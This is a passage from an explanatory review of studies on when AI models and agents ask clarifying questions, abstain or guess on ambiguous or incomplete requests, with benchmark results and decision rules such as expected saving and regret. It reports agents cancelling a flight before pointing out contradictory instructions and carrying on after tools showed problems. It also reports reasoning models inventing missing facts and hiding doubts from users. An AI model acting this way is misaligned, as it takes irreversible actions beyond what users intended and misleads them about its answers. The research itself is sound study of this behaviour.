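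Even so, a model can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still not ask about it. GPT-4.1 flagged ambiguous questions 24 percentage points more often than clear ones, so it could partly tell them apart, yet it asked about only 0.3% of the ambiguous ones. Claude Haiku asked most often, but slightly more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones. Of the three models that asked with any frequency, only Claude Sonnet asked mainly about the ambiguous questions.

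The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use than in the experiment. The experiment's prompt requests an answer, which discourages questions. The scoring also has no separate category for a reply that names all three actresses who played Annie, although in a chat such a reply may help the user more than a question would.

In a further test, the models received Wikipedia passages with each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The models asked for clarification even less often. Claude Haiku's ask rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4% and Claude Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%.

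When asked whether questions were ambiguous, six models recognised fewer of the ambiguous ones with the passages than without them. Su and Cardie conclude that models take a relevant passage as a sign that the question can be answered. But for most models, false alarms fell by more than correct recognitions did. GPT-4o, for example, recognised 62% of the ambiguous questions with the passages, down from 80%, while its false alarms fell from 62% to 36%. By the average in the table, nine of the ten models became better at telling ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. The passages thus seem to help models see which questions are ambiguous, while making them less inclined to ask.

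### Does size help?

The early studies provide little evidence about the effect of model size. The two models in Kuhn and colleagues' study differed in training, and the one that detected ambiguity better had been trained on additional human-written examples. The CLAMBER study included two sizes of Llama 2, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and both averaged 51%. ChatGPT did better than either, but OpenAI has not published its size.

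Larger models have a modest advantage in later results. In three of the four same-family pairs in the table above, the larger model was better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, by 2 to 9 points. The exception was Qwen2.5, where both sizes were close to chance.

Yang and colleagues tested whether three sizes of the newer Qwen3 could tell when a request needed clarification. On one set of artificial requests, accuracy rose from 56% with 8 billion parameters to 74% with 14 billion and 77% with 32 billion. On the CLAMBER queries, it rose from 53% to 62%, then fell to 58%. On the set of vague instructions, the three models scored 83%, 80% and 84%, all below the 88% a model would get by asking every time.

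CLAMBER remained difficult. The best untrained model in Yang and colleagues' comparison scored 62%. ChatGPT had scored 54% two years earlier, but part of that difference may come from the prompts.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines a broader ability, abstention. A model abstains if it avoids a definite answer, whether by asking a question, expressing doubt or saying that it doesn't know. The benchmark's 20 datasets include questions with false premises, questions nobody can answer and questions about recent events. They also include ambiguous questions and questions with missing facts, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't stated.

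Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to how often it abstained when it should. This result is an average over all the datasets, so it is weak evidence about underspecified questions. On school maths problems with facts removed, models that solved more of the complete problems also abstained more often on the incomplete ones. Abstention on requests with missing information may therefore have improved somewhat with model size, even though the average barely changed.

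Training after the first stage had a clearer effect. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. Learning from example conversations and then from human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but worsened it on questions with missing facts. The sharp drop came with the example conversations, which the researchers suggest contained too few incomplete requests.

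### Does reasoning help?

The same study found that two models with additional training in reasoning through problems in writing abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They also did worse on maths and science questions with missing facts, even though their training had improved them most in those subjects. In many cases they invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem.

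Raising one model's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy on complete problems. It did not improve abstention on the incomplete school maths problems, and it reduced abstention on another set of unanswerable problems. Varying the reasoning effort of o1, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI, gave mixed results.

The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. This is the same gap that Su and Cardie found, but here it appears within a single response. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, yet fail to tell the user when it can't.

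The results for newer reasoning models also depend on the test. Yang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base. R1 was much worse than V3 at deciding which artificial requests needed clarification (54% against 78%), but did about as well on CLAMBER (58% against 59%).

More reasoning did help gpt-oss-120b in the flight reservation test by Zhao and colleagues, but in that test the model could read in the search results that a second match existed. A maths problem with a missing number contains no such clue. Reasoning may help models follow up a visible sign of trouble more than it helps them notice that something is missing.

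### Pairing incomplete tasks with complete ones

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises false alarms by pairing tasks. Each of its 263 pairs has a task the agent should carry out and a version with one change that means it should hold back. The agent passes the first version if it acts. It passes the second if it takes no critical action and ends by refusing or asking for clarification. A pair counts only if the agent passes both, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average.

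Two of the eight types of change concern incomplete requests. One removes a detail that the task needs, and the other makes it unclear which action the user wants. The other six include failed tools, contradictory instructions and high stakes. The table below shows the share of pairs that models from four developers got right on the two incomplete-request types, with models ordered from smaller or older to larger or newer.

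| Models | Missing detail | Unclear action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 52%, 58%, 55% | 43%, 37%, 50% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 | 44%, 41%, 50%, 46%, 51%, 61% | 19%, 40%, 37%, 38%, 50%, 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro | 34%, 69% | 28%, 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, V4 Pro | 52%, 52% | 43%, 43% |

There are only 30 to 39 pairs of each type and each task was run once, so a ten-point difference amounts to three or four pairs. The rise from 34% to 69% between the Gemini models is too large to dismiss, and GPT-5.5 is well ahead of GPT-4o on missing details. On unclear actions, GPT models improved up to GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 did markedly worse. Difficulty with the tasks themselves doesn't explain the drop, because among pairs where the model completed the clear version, GPT-5.4 held back on 67% of the unclear versions and GPT-5.5 on 37%.

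Newer models may find missing details easier to catch because a tool often can't run without them. An agent that tries to book a flight with no date has an empty field to fill. But if the request is unclear about which of two actions the user wants, either action will run without an error.

Across all eight types, the models passed 81% of the tasks they should carry out and 59% of those where they should hold back. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mostly by holding back more often when they should, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at the tasks they should carry out and worse at holding back. On average, a model that completed the version of a task it should carry out was very slightly less likely to hold back on the version where it should.

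An agent also has to notice the problem before it acts. In one task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Liu and colleagues also examined tasks where the problem, such as a failed check or conflicting records, became apparent only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent carried on after a tool had returned evidence of the problem.

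## Asking or guessing: how often models of different strength ask

Su and Cardie found that chat models almost never ask for clarification when answering factual questions. Agents ask far more often when they have a long task and a tool for asking the user questions. The fullest comparison of such agents is LHAW, a benchmark that Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released in February 2026.

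It contains 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three older benchmarks. A hundred come from MCP-Atlas, where an agent handles requests by calling tools on real servers, and a hundred from SWE-Bench Pro, where it fixes faults in real software. The other 85 come from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company, and are all variations on 13 original tasks. In one of those originals, the user asks for a spreadsheet's header cells to be sky blue and gives the exact colour code. The incomplete version tells the agent to change the colour but doesn't name one.

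Without the missing information, agents always failed 146 of the 233 candidate office tasks (critical), had mixed results on 54 (divergent) and always succeeded on 15 (benign). The researchers discarded the other 18. The final set across all three benchmarks has 121 critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign tasks.

Five models then attempted the tasks with and without the tool for asking, except that Claude Opus 4.5 did not attempt the software repairs. A task counts as solved if any of a model's three attempts succeeded. Being able to ask raised the average share of solved tasks from 44% to 73% on MCP-Atlas, from 30% to 37% on TheAgentCompany and from 73% to 79% on SWE-Bench Pro. With complete instructions, the averages were 96%, 66% and 91%. Most of the gain came from critical tasks. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 solved 14% of the critical tasks without the tool and 70% with it, while its score on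 divergent tasks rose only from 73% to 77%.

Every agent's instructions warned that the task might lack critical information, told the agent to ask the user for any missing details, and mentioned that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Few users give their assistants such a warning, so the same models would probably ask less often in ordinary use.

### Larger and smaller models from the same company

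The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question. The figure in brackets is how many percentage points more tasks the model solved when it could ask questions than when it couldn't.

| Model | TheAgentCompany | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% (+7.1) | 73% (+31) | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% (+5.9) | 73% (+32) | 11% (0) |
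| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% (+4.8) | 63% (+26 or +31) | 12% (+4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% (+4.2) | 50% (+21) | 0% (−1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% (+6.5) | 97% (+32) | 81% (+22) |

Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in its 300 runs on MCP-Atlas and gained 32 points, or about 0.17 points per question. The paper reports that Sonnet asked in 73% of runs, but a separate count in the same paper puts it at 167 runs, or 56%, which fits the 186 questions. The paper also gives two different figures for Gemini 3 Pro's gain on MCP-Atlas, so that gain can't be used in comparisons.

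On TheAgentCompany, the larger model of each pair asked less often and gained more from each question. Opus gained 0.08 points per question and Sonnet 0.04, while Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.24 and Flash 0.10. The ask rates in the table imply about twice as many questions as these figures do, but the larger model in each pair still gains more per question when recalculated from those rates. One would expect this pattern if the larger models could infer more of what was missing. However, each model's gain was only four to six tasks out of 85.

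The pattern does not hold on the other two benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas, the two Claude models asked equally often and gained about the same per question (0.15 for Opus and 0.17 for Sonnet), while Gemini 3 Pro asked more often than Flash. Pro also asked more often on the software repairs, where Flash never asked. Across the five comparisons within a model family, the larger model asked less often in two, equally often in one and more often in two.

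The two Claude models did differ in when questions helped them. Pu and colleagues removed one piece of information from 38 MCP-Atlas tasks and two pieces from 62 others. With one piece missing, Opus solved 61% of tasks without asking and Sonnet 45%, and the option to ask raised their scores by 13 and 32 points. With two pieces missing, they scored about the same without asking (39% and 35%), and the option to ask added 42 points for Opus and 32 for Sonnet. Opus, the stronger model, seems to have guessed better when little was missing and made better use of answers when more was missing. With so few tasks, this is suggestive at best.

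### Differences between companies

The differences between companies' models are much larger. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of the software-repair runs, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three could do the work, since they solved 88%, 96% and 93% of the complete tasks, respectively.

Frequent asking helped GPT-5.2 on the software repairs, raising its score by 22 points to 91%, the highest of any model on the incomplete tasks. On MCP-Atlas, it asked roughly 480 questions to gain the same 32 points that Sonnet gained with 186. A language model reviewed the MCP-Atlas runs with questions and judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its runs, Sonnet in 22% and Opus in 15%. It also judged that GPT-5.2 asked too little in 21% of its runs and each Claude model in 25%, so GPT-5.2 still missed information it needed in some runs, despite asking more overall.

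GPT-5.2 distinguished somewhat between gaps that mattered and gaps that didn't. In a separate comparison on the office tasks, it asked in 74% of runs on critical tasks and 58% on benign ones. But when the researchers had it write a plan before carrying out the task, it asked in 77% of runs on critical tasks and 88% on benign ones. Writing a plan seems to have exposed many open choices that the model could have settled by itself.

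### Telling the model how busy the user is

Pu and colleagues also tested whether a model asks less when the user's time is more valuable. They added one of three notes to Sonnet 4.5's instructions on MCP-Atlas. The first described a user in a live session, waiting to answer questions. The second described a user who was working on other things but available, and the third described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The gain from asking is the increase in the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed. Without asking, that share was 39.3%.

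| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |

A few sentences in the prompt more than doubled the number of questions, but the extra questions became less useful. Removing the note about a busy executive added 62 questions and 6.6 points, or about 0.11 points per question. A note that the user was waiting added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points, or 0.03 per question. Sonnet therefore tended to drop its less valuable questions first, which follows the rule for deciding when to ask. It asked 0.99 times per run on critical tasks when the user was waiting, and 0.22 times on benign tasks when the user was a busy executive.

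But the notes also gave instructions. The one about the waiting user told the agent not to guess, while the one about the executive told it to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The test therefore can't separate how well Sonnet judges whether an interruption is worthwhile from how well it follows instructions.

The same model can ask at very different rates in different studies, even on tasks from the same set. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* ran three of these models for 100 sessions each on a selection of the incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, compared with 87% in the earlier results on TheAgentCompany. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, compared with 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none, compared with 32%. The order of the models stayed the same, so the ranking may be more reliable than the rates.

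### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents ask more about incomplete requests than about complete ones. It used 500 user reports of software faults from the code-sharing site GitHub, all of which human reviewers had already judged complete. GPT-4o condensed each report into a summary that described the general problem but left out details such as error messages and code samples. The agent received either the full report or the summary, and could question a simulated user who had the full report.

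The researchers tried three instructions. The neutral one told the agent to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise go ahead. The moderate one told it to check carefully for missing details first, and the strong one warned the agent that its success depended on having every relevant detail. Each cell in the table gives the share of incomplete reports the agent asked about, then the share of complete ones.

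| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |

Larger and newer Claude models generally did better. With the neutral instruction, Sonnet 3.5 asked about more of the incomplete reports than the smaller Haiku 3.5, and the newer Sonnet 4 asked about nearly three times as many as Sonnet 3.5. With the strong instruction, the gap between the two figures was 28 points for Haiku 3.5, 54 for Sonnet 3.5 and 79 for Sonnet 4. This order held except with the moderate instruction, to which Sonnet 3.5 responded much more than Sonnet 4 did. The researchers attribute the Sonnet models'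 lead to better instruction following. The test counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so it may undercount questions from models that explore the code first.

Encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about almost every report, complete or not, but made DeepSeek-V2 ask less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, although it repairs software about as well as Sonnet 4 when the report is complete. To get questions from it in another part of the study, the researchers had to add a separate phase in which it could only write questions and wait for replies. They describe it as following a fixed routine for this type of task. In one run, Qwen filled in a missing detail from memory of an internet standard and happened to be right. The researchers warn that correct assumptions of this kind may have inflated its score. A model may also have seen the solution to a public GitHub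 issue during training, which would make guessing work better on the benchmark than on a user's private code.

When the instructions required questions, stronger Claude models asked only slightly more than weaker ones. Haiku 3.5 averaged 3.5 questions per task, Sonnet 3.5 averaged 3.8 and Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0, while Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0. Sonnet 4 gathered about as much new information as Qwen with fewer questions, as measured by how far the answers moved a numerical representation of the task's meaning. The researchers attribute this to Sonnet 4 looking through the code first and asking only about what it could not find there.

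The summaries were vaguer than most incomplete reports people write, which usually still include error messages or links. They should therefore have been easier to recognize as incomplete, but Sonnet 4 missed one in five of them even with the strong instruction.

### Asking in the middle of a search

An agent searching the web may discover that a request is ambiguous only when it sees the results. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark built from 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several linked searches to answer. Each question contains one to three ambiguous steps. One is about a Pathea Games video game that "won an award", a description that fits two of the studio's games. If the agent picks the wrong game, it still finds a publisher for it, and nothing in the later searches reveals the mistake. If the agent asks, the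 simulated user tells it which award the game won.

Ten models have results for both a neutral prompt, which did not mention ambiguity, and a prompt that reminded them to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary. With the reminder, the average number of clarifying questions per task rose from 0.55 to 1.05, and detection F1, the counterpart of Ask-F1 for ambiguous steps, rose from 45.3% to 64.9%. Average accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

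The rise is small partly because guessing often works. The researchers compared nine models on 146 ambiguous steps that all of them reached. Agents got past 56.5% of the steps where they guessed after at most three searches, and 93.4% of the steps where they searched and then asked. So agents would have passed many of the steps without asking. The rise is also small because the final answer depends on getting every step right, and four fifths of the tasks had more than one ambiguous step.

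With the reminder, models asked half a question more per task and their accuracy rose by about five points. By the rule for deciding when to ask, the reminder was worthwhile on average if answering one question burdens the user less than about a tenth as much as getting a wrong answer. The benefit varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 12 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as often and lost one point, or about two of the 211 tasks.

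The researchers also ran five of the models on versions without ambiguity, which provides a measure of ability that doesn't depend on asking.

| Model | Correct, no ambiguity | Ambiguous steps where it asked | Correct, neutral prompt | Correct, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 60% | 41% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 32% | 36% | 39% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 71% | 49% | 43% | 50% |
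| Hunyuan 3.0 | 46% | 23% | 16% | 24% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 43% | 25% | 16% | 15% |

The three models that did well on clear questions also asked about more of the ambiguous steps than the two weaker ones. Of those three, Doubao did slightly worse than DeepSeek on clear questions but asked about roughly 1.5 times as many ambiguous steps. Ability may help a model ask when a step is ambiguous, but models of similar ability can still differ a great deal in how often they do.

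Doubao also asked more when it reasoned more. Raising its reasoning effort from medium to high increased the share of ambiguous steps it caught from 37% to 47%. As in the flight reservation test, the search results gave the model a visible sign of ambiguity.

Searching more did not replace asking. Agents that made more than three searches and then guessed got past 51.9% of the ambiguous steps, a slightly lower share than agents that guessed sooner. Tao and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps searching has often found several candidates and should ask the user to choose. The steps that prompted more searching may also have been harder, which would explain some of the difference.

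A model can ask good questions but far too few of them. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen3.6-Max asked the user a question in only about one task in 15. In 95% of the steps where it asked, there was an ambiguity and the question correctly targeted it. The 95% figure comes from only about 15 questions, though, and they may have concerned the most obvious cases.

### Agents that assume instead of asking

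Research agents have an especially strong reason to ask, because a misunderstanding can spoil a long report that the user then has to read. Wen and colleagues examined what researchers leave out when they use such an agent. Three junior researchers saved the questions they had to rewrite to get a satisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final version added information missing from the first. The missing information was most often the scope of the question, such as a period or population (45%), followed by exact technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

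They then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks, without telling the agents that anything might be missing. Two of the agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, are small models trained to do research. The third was GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu. The table shows the range of results across the three benchmarks when all three kinds of detail were removed.

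| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When details were missing, GPT-5.4's average score on one benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.22, DR Tulu's from 0.79 to 0.29 and Tongyi's from 0.84 to 0.33. Even GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in fewer than 10% of cases when only one kind of detail was missing. The cited documents supported the agents' claims about as often as when no details were missing, so readers had little warning that the reports answered questions the users had not meant to ask.

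GPT-5.4 asked most often, but it scored lowest of the three on that benchmark when the questions were complete, so this does not show that models better at research ask more. DR Tulu's public demonstration did not support follow-up messages, so users had to submit each revised question as a new one. A model built to turn one question into one report gets little training in asking for clarification.

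DR Tulu often noticed missing information without asking about it. On another benchmark, it stated an assumption in 51% of its answers and asked a question in only 1%. Tongyi stated an assumption in 18% of its answers on the same benchmark, a difference that counting only questions would miss.

### How often people ask

People don't ask about every ambiguous phrase, so the right ask rate for an assistant is below 100%. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which pairs of people built structures from coloured blocks in Minecraft. One person could see the target structure and gave instructions, and the other placed the blocks.

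The builders hardly ever asked what an ambiguous word such as "this" or "that" referred to. Often the answer made no difference, as when the instructor said "that's perfect". They mostly asked about missing details of the task, such as the colour or direction of the next blocks. They also often placed the blocks first and then asked something like "like that?". This makes sense when mistakes are easy to fix, and here the instructor is watching and moving a block takes seconds. The habit would suit an agent editing a draft better than one sending emails, which are hard to take back.

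The researchers gave language models the same conversations up to the points where people had asked a question or the wording was ambiguous. In one conversation, the instructor referred to "the previous one". The human builder guessed and had to redo the work, while a model asked which of two things the instructor meant. The human builders asked about none of the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the scene. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters asked a relevant question about two, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion asked about five. Across all the test points, the larger model asked 383 questions and the smaller one asked 278.

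Models that reasoned step by step also asked more questions. Llama 2 asked 276 by default, 303 when told to think step by step, and 327 when it also saw a worked example. The example showed a builder noticing an unclear instruction and deciding to ask about it, so the last increase may come from imitation rather than reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a small model trained to reason, asked 354, but it differs from Llama 2 in many other ways.

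The setup also encouraged the models to ask more questions. Their instructions required a question if anything was potentially unclear, and the required answer format had a space for one. The human builders had no such instruction. Madge and colleagues did not measure whether the models' extra questions would have improved the buildings, so the higher counts could reflect either closer attention to ambiguity or unnecessary questions.

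### Ability, training and instructions

Most of the agents in these tests ask too rarely, so a model that gets better at recognising gaps will usually ask more questions at first. Sonnet 4 asked about more of the incomplete software reports than its predecessor, and Doubao asked about more ambiguous steps when it reasoned longer. Asking fewer questions would be a better sign of progress for a model like GPT-5.2, which already asks in most runs. The best evidence here for that kind of progress is that larger models asked fewer questions on TheAgentCompany, but the same models did not show the same pattern on MCP-Atlas.

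Instructions can change the ask rate more than a new generation of model does. With the neutral instruction in the software test, the share of incomplete reports that prompted a question rose 37 points from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4. Giving Sonnet 3.5 the moderate instruction instead raised its share by 72 points, but a quarter of the complete reports then prompted questions too.

Some similarly capable models, such as Qwen 3 Coder and Sonnet 4, ask at very different rates, most likely because they were trained differently. But models don't always differ this much. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models each asked for clarification or declined to answer on 31.7% to 35.9% of factual questions that no longer made clear what they were about.

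Developers can also train a model to ask fewer questions without making it less successful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to choose questions that matter to a programming task and that users can answer. It helped a coding agent solve about as many incomplete tasks as GPT-5 did, while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

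## Choosing the question that changes the outcome

An assistant that has decided to ask must still choose what to ask. A question is useful if different answers would lead the assistant to do different things. Otherwise it only takes up the user's time, even if the assistant learns a lot from the answer.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to hire a van to move furniture out of an office. The furniture is on one of four floors, each equally likely, and there is a 10% chance that it includes a piano, which fits only in a large van. If the assistant books a small van and there is a piano, the user loses 120 minutes on a second trip. If it books a large van and there is no piano, the user loses 20 minutes because the depot for large vans is further away. The building has a lift, so the floor doesn't affect which van is best.

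One standard way to choose a question is by its information gain, the average amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty, measured as entropy. Asking about the floor gains 2 bits, and asking about the piano only 0.47. An assistant that maximises information gain therefore asks about the floor, even though the answer cannot change the booking and so saves the user nothing.

The piano question does save time. Without it, the assistant's best choice is the small van, which loses the user 12 minutes on average (10% of 120), compared with 18 for the large one (90% of 20). With the answer, the assistant books the right van every time, so asking saves 12 minutes on average, well above the three minutes the question would take in the earlier examples. If a piano were only 1% likely, asking would save just 1.2 minutes on average, and the assistant should not ask. It also should not ask if both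 depots were equally close, because the large van would be right either way.

Information gain is a better guide when it measures uncertainty about what the user wants done, rather than about the situation in general. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of agents that handle retail and airline requests. They scored each question by how much more probable the exchange made a written statement of the user's goal:

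gain = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

They averaged this over the tokens of the goal. A question about something outside the goal, like the floor in the van example, should gain almost nothing. But the measure gives every part of the goal the same weight, so a minor preference can count as much as a detail that would make the whole task fail.

Five agents completed 27.3% of tasks on average when the trained model asked the questions, compared with 23.6% with no questions. The trained model has 1.7 billion parameters and asked about 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters asked 2.6, and the agents completed 23.0% of tasks, slightly fewer than with no questions.

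Larger untrained models asked questions that helped more, but they did not ask fewer. Deng and colleagues had three sizes of Qwen3 ask questions for the same agent. Without any questions, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks. It completed 11.9% with the 8-billion-parameter model, which asked 2.7 questions per task, 16.3% with the 14-billion model, which asked 5.1, and 17.4% with the 30-billion model, which asked 3.8. The agent completed only 18% even with the user's full intent in its prompt, so good questions had little room to help. The test was also small, with only 165 tasks.

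### Facts that change a plan

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each missing fact matters to a decision. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and drawing up nurses' rosters. The agent receives a short request and incomplete or outdated records. An operator, usually a simulated user, knows the missing facts. The agent can ask questions and run a solver, a program that finds the best plan for given conditions. The operator may send up to 15 messages and answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?"

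A plan that would be impossible to carry out has a loss of 1. Any other plan loses the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that doesn't know whether a fact holds can play safe by choosing the plan whose worse case is least bad. The loss in that worse case is the regret of not knowing the fact:

regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)

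The regret is zero if the same plan is best either way. Unlike the average saving in the van example, it doesn't depend on probability. The safest choice in that example is the large van, so the regret is 20 minutes whether a piano is 10% or 1% likely.

In one task, the agent plans a morning's door-to-door rides with two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. According to the records, vehicle 1 has until 11:40 to return to the depot, but the operator knows that it must be back by 10:00. The shortest routes that meet the earlier deadline are about 35% longer than the shortest routes the records allow, which gives this fact a regret of 0.353. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, but this fact has a regret of zero because the best plan already has vehicle 2 back by then. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a twin, meaning that it has the same form as one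 that matters but concerns a different object and does not change the best plan.

The regret also depends on what the agent has already found out, so the best next question can change with every answer. For example, the records omit a rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes. The rule's regret is zero for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for an agent that knows all the other hidden facts. For the second agent, the regret for vehicle 1's deadline falls to 0.007.

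A fact can have low regret and still be dangerous to ignore. A regret of 0.007 means that an agent that suspects an earlier deadline can allow for it with little loss. But an agent that trusts the recorded deadline of 11:40 may send vehicle 1 on a route that gets back too late, and its plan then fails completely.

Conversely, a fact can matter a great deal to the user without changing the plan. In a task about blending sweets, using the true price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same. The user would want to know about the lost profit, but the agent doesn't need to ask about the price. The true price of maltose does change the recipe, and has a regret of 0.093. Tang and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a Battleship game, in which asking questions with high information gain did not by itself improve play.

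### How well agents choose

Four models attempted all 43 tasks, both when they could get the hidden facts only from the operator and when they received every fact in advance. The table shows the average loss of each model's first plan, and the shares of relevant facts and of twins the model learned before submitting it.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss when it had to ask | Loss with all facts | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
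|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but when it had to ask for them, its first plan was impossible to carry out on 58% of tasks. For all four models, missing facts caused more loss than weak planning did.

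GPT-6.1 Sol also asked the most questions and had the lowest loss. It seems to have done better by asking more questions rather than by choosing better ones, since it asked about twice as many as Gemini but learned only a third more of the relevant facts. Three of the models learned relevant facts 5 to 11 percentage points more often than twins, but for each model the margins of error for the two shares overlap. GLM asked too few questions to show any preference.

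On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's questions did not favor the facts that mattered. It asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of their irrelevant twins. Its loss was 0.88, compared with 0.07 when it had all the facts. These tasks involve too many flights, vessels or clients for an agent to ask about them all in 15 messages.

The comparison with twins is somewhat harsh, because the agent cannot know before asking that vehicle 2's deadline is 10:40 and not 9:30. A question may be sensible when asked, even if the answer changes nothing. The agent could still choose better questions by drafting a plan first and checking which changes would disrupt it. If vehicle 1 returns at 11:30 in the draft and vehicle 2 at 9:00, an unexpected deadline is more likely to be a problem for vehicle 1. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank possible questions in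 this way.

The results come from one run per task, and Tang and colleagues describe the project as ongoing. Three of the four models are also light "Flash" versions, so the table is weak evidence about what happens as models become more capable. The ban on general questions probably makes the tasks harder than real work, where a dispatcher could give a useful answer to "has anything changed today?"

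### How people reply to a wrong plan

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator, in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. The participants weren't experts, so they received notes with the facts an expert would know. In 43% of their replies to incorrect plans, they rejected the plan or hinted at the problem without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated operator left out that fact in only 7% of its replies to incorrect plans. For the main results, the researchers used a simulated operator adjusted to match people's habits, which left out the fact 48% of the time.

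An overly helpful simulated user can hide poor questioning. The agent's first plan was impossible to carry out in 48.5% of runs with the ordinary simulated operator, compared with 32.9% with people. After up to two revisions, the figures fell to 6.1% with the simulated operator and 7.6% with people. The agent could submit a bad plan, learn from the simulated operator what was wrong with it, and fix it without having asked a good question. Real staff may be more forthcoming than the participants, who faced no consequences if the plan failed.

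Even with the adjusted operator, revisions narrowed the differences between models. After revision, the average loss was 0.42 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.45 for Gemini and DeepSeek. GLM's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62, although it had asked almost no questions. Tang and colleagues therefore judge questioning by the first plan alone. In tests that score only the final result, a model that recovers well from mistakes can appear to be good at asking questions.

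### Solving a problem and seeing what it lacks

A model might need no special skill to ask good questions if working through a problem were enough to reveal what is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested this with logic puzzles, planning problems and school maths problems, each lacking exactly one necessary fact. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many she has now. The model is given a list of possible questions and has to choose the one whose answer would make the problem solvable. For the logic puzzles, the list had 38 options on average.

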